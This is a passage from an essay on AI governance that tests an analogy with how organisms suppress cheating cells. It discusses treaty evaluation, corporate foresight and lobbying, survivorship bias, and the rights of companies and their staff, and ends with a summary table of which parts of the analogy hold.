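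Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, put more weight on deliberate change. They describe the League of Nations and the United Nations as attempts by policymakers to escape the blind selection of war, which had some success but fell far short of their aim. They add that in a science-fiction world, competition between planets might solve global problems, but the losers would suffer terribly.

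The reply is convincing where people can compare institutions. National AI regulators differ, for example, and one country can copy another's incident-reporting system after seeing how it performs. The reply is less convincing for a single global institution, because there is no other to compare it with.

Hermida and Okasha raise the same difficulty about the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth regulates its environment much as an organism does. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, argues that the hypothesis would make sense if natural selection included differences in persistence as well as in reproduction. Hermida and Okasha agree that selection doesn't require reproduction, but they think it requires a population. If a coin slightly biased towards heads lands heads once, nobody can tell whether the bias or chance was responsible.

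A single AI treaty would pose the same problem. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without an effective treaty and 1% a year with one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 82% without an effective treaty and 90% with one. Someone who began with even odds on whether the treaty worked should be only about 53% confident after a quiet decade. To find out sooner, the treaty's designers would have to track more frequent events, such as inspectors catching or missing deliberately planted violations.

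### Companies can see a rule coming

Companies can read draft laws and act before they take effect, whereas a tumour cannot prepare for a drug that doctors have not yet given. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared that the United States would tighten its export controls, which it did in October. If governments announced a future cap on training, developers might rush to finish their largest runs before it took effect.

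Companies can also change the rules that govern them. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that it did not consider GPT-3 a high-risk system in itself, according to *Time*, and the final AI Act does not automatically treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. Other companies lobbied for the same outcome, so it is hard to say how much difference OpenAI made.

The influence is clearer with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. In August 2024 legislators removed much of the state's power to sue careless developers before any harm had occurred, a change Anthropic had suggested. The governor vetoed the bill anyway. Anthropic may have been right that officials knew too little to judge safety plans in advance. But it also stood to gain from the change, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive mattered.

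Richerson and colleagues offer a simple model of institutional change, in which people vote on a new rule and their votes are weighted by power. If opponents of an AI rule have on average twice the influence of its supporters, the rule needs support from more than two-thirds of the population. Support can rise from 50% to 66% with no visible effect, and a small further rise then changes the law. Richerson and colleagues think this is roughly why the fossil fuel industry has been able to block most action on climate change even though majorities favour it. If AI developers keep getting richer, the threshold will keep rising, which is an argument for legislating early.

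Foresight also helps suppression, sometimes a great deal. A company can respond to a penalty that nobody has ever paid, whereas selection responds only to losses that have already happened. Unlike mutant cells, developers can also recognise that a race endangers all of them and ask for rules that bind their rivals.

AI companies' ability to plan ahead probably weakens fixed rules most, such as a computing threshold or a published test, because companies have time to study them. Deterrents are the measures that foresight makes more effective, and they benefit most from it, provided companies believe the government will use them. A regulator could therefore announce penalties well in advance but keep the dates and some details of its inspections secret.

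### Only the survivors are visible

Rönn, in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, argues that survivorship bias may make cooperation look easier than it is. This basic point is sound, because biologists study transitions mainly through the lineages that completed them. Rönn also suggests that life may tend to destroy itself, which could explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, but this is very speculative.

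Looking only at survivors can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 groups of cells start to cooperate, and half of them have a way to suppress cheats. Ten of those 500 survive, and all of the other 500 fail. Biologists who study the ten survivors could correctly infer that suppression was necessary, but they might also infer that it usually works, when it failed in 98% of the groups that had it.

The evolutionary record contains some evidence about how hard transitions are. Multicellularity evolved independently at least 25 times, which suggests that its simpler forms are not extremely unlikely to evolve, but the complex cell seems to have arisen only once, roughly two billion years after life began. These counts don't include failed attempts.

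Defenders of the comparison can reply that models and experiments do record failures, as with the six models that Ågren and colleagues used and the selection of red and green bacteria. This answers the objection as it applies to the mechanism, since there is good evidence that suppressors reduce cheating. But it is only weak evidence of the success rate in the history of life, where conditions may have differed from those a modeller chooses.

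Evolution also didn't have to succeed at the first attempt. Suppose each attempt to govern AI has a 30% chance of working. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 83%, but if the first failure is final, the chance is only 30%. Many failures would not be final. A leaked model that helps fraudsters, for example, does limited damage and leaves regulators better informed. It therefore matters a great deal whether the first serious failures are of that kind. Evolution had no need to limit its early failures in this way, so it is no guide to how AI developers could do so.

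### A body may sacrifice its cells

A human body replaces roughly 330 billion cells a day. More than nine in ten developing T cells die in the thymus, most because they would be useless rather than harmful. Honeybee workers also eat eggs that have done no harm. A T cell's death wrongs no one, because the cell has no experiences or plans.

A regulator that closed nine in ten AI companies as a precaution would harm their staff, owners and customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. People are entitled to know the accusation against them, to answer it and to appeal. The moral difference between people and cells therefore weighs most against copying forms of suppression that act before any offence or exclude some members permanently. A licensing authority should let a rejected company apply again, even though a body can bar nearly all its cells from the germline for life.

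Companies aren't people, and closing one kills nobody, but the people behind it can lose a lot. Many of a company's legal rights exist to protect them. For example, in 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which had employed about 85,000 people, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost nothing was left of it. Penalties that a regulator can reverse, such as suspending a training run, are safer while the facts are in dispute.

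The moral difference also means that people rightly expect more protection from an AI regulator than evolution provides against cancer, even though the regulator has to use gentler methods than an immune system. Selection acts only weakly on diseases that strike after the usual age of reproduction, which is partly why cancer is so common in old people. A defence that lets many 70-year-olds die can therefore be adequate by evolutionary standards.

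### What carries over

In the table, "mechanism" means that something can work among developers for much the same reason that it works in nature. "Prediction" means that biology also gives some reason to expect it to happen.

| Part of the comparison | What carries over | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defectors spread if nothing suppresses them | Prediction, but a weak one | Companies outgrow and copy one another, but what the market rewards varies |
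| Suppression leads to better evasion | Prediction | Companies can plan their evasion in advance |
| Policing | Mechanism | It acts on present behaviour and doesn't depend on reproduction |
| Fair meiosis | Mechanism, in part | Sharing the gains makes racing less attractive, but companies can lobby for exceptions |
| Germline sequestration | Mechanism, in part | Licences can limit who trains models, but routines and published models spread without a licence |
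| Good suppressors arise without a designer | Neither | There is only one world, and selection among states is slow |
| Attempts at suppression usually succeed | Neither | Most failed attempts left no record |
| The whole may sacrifice its parts | Neither | People have rights, and cells do not |
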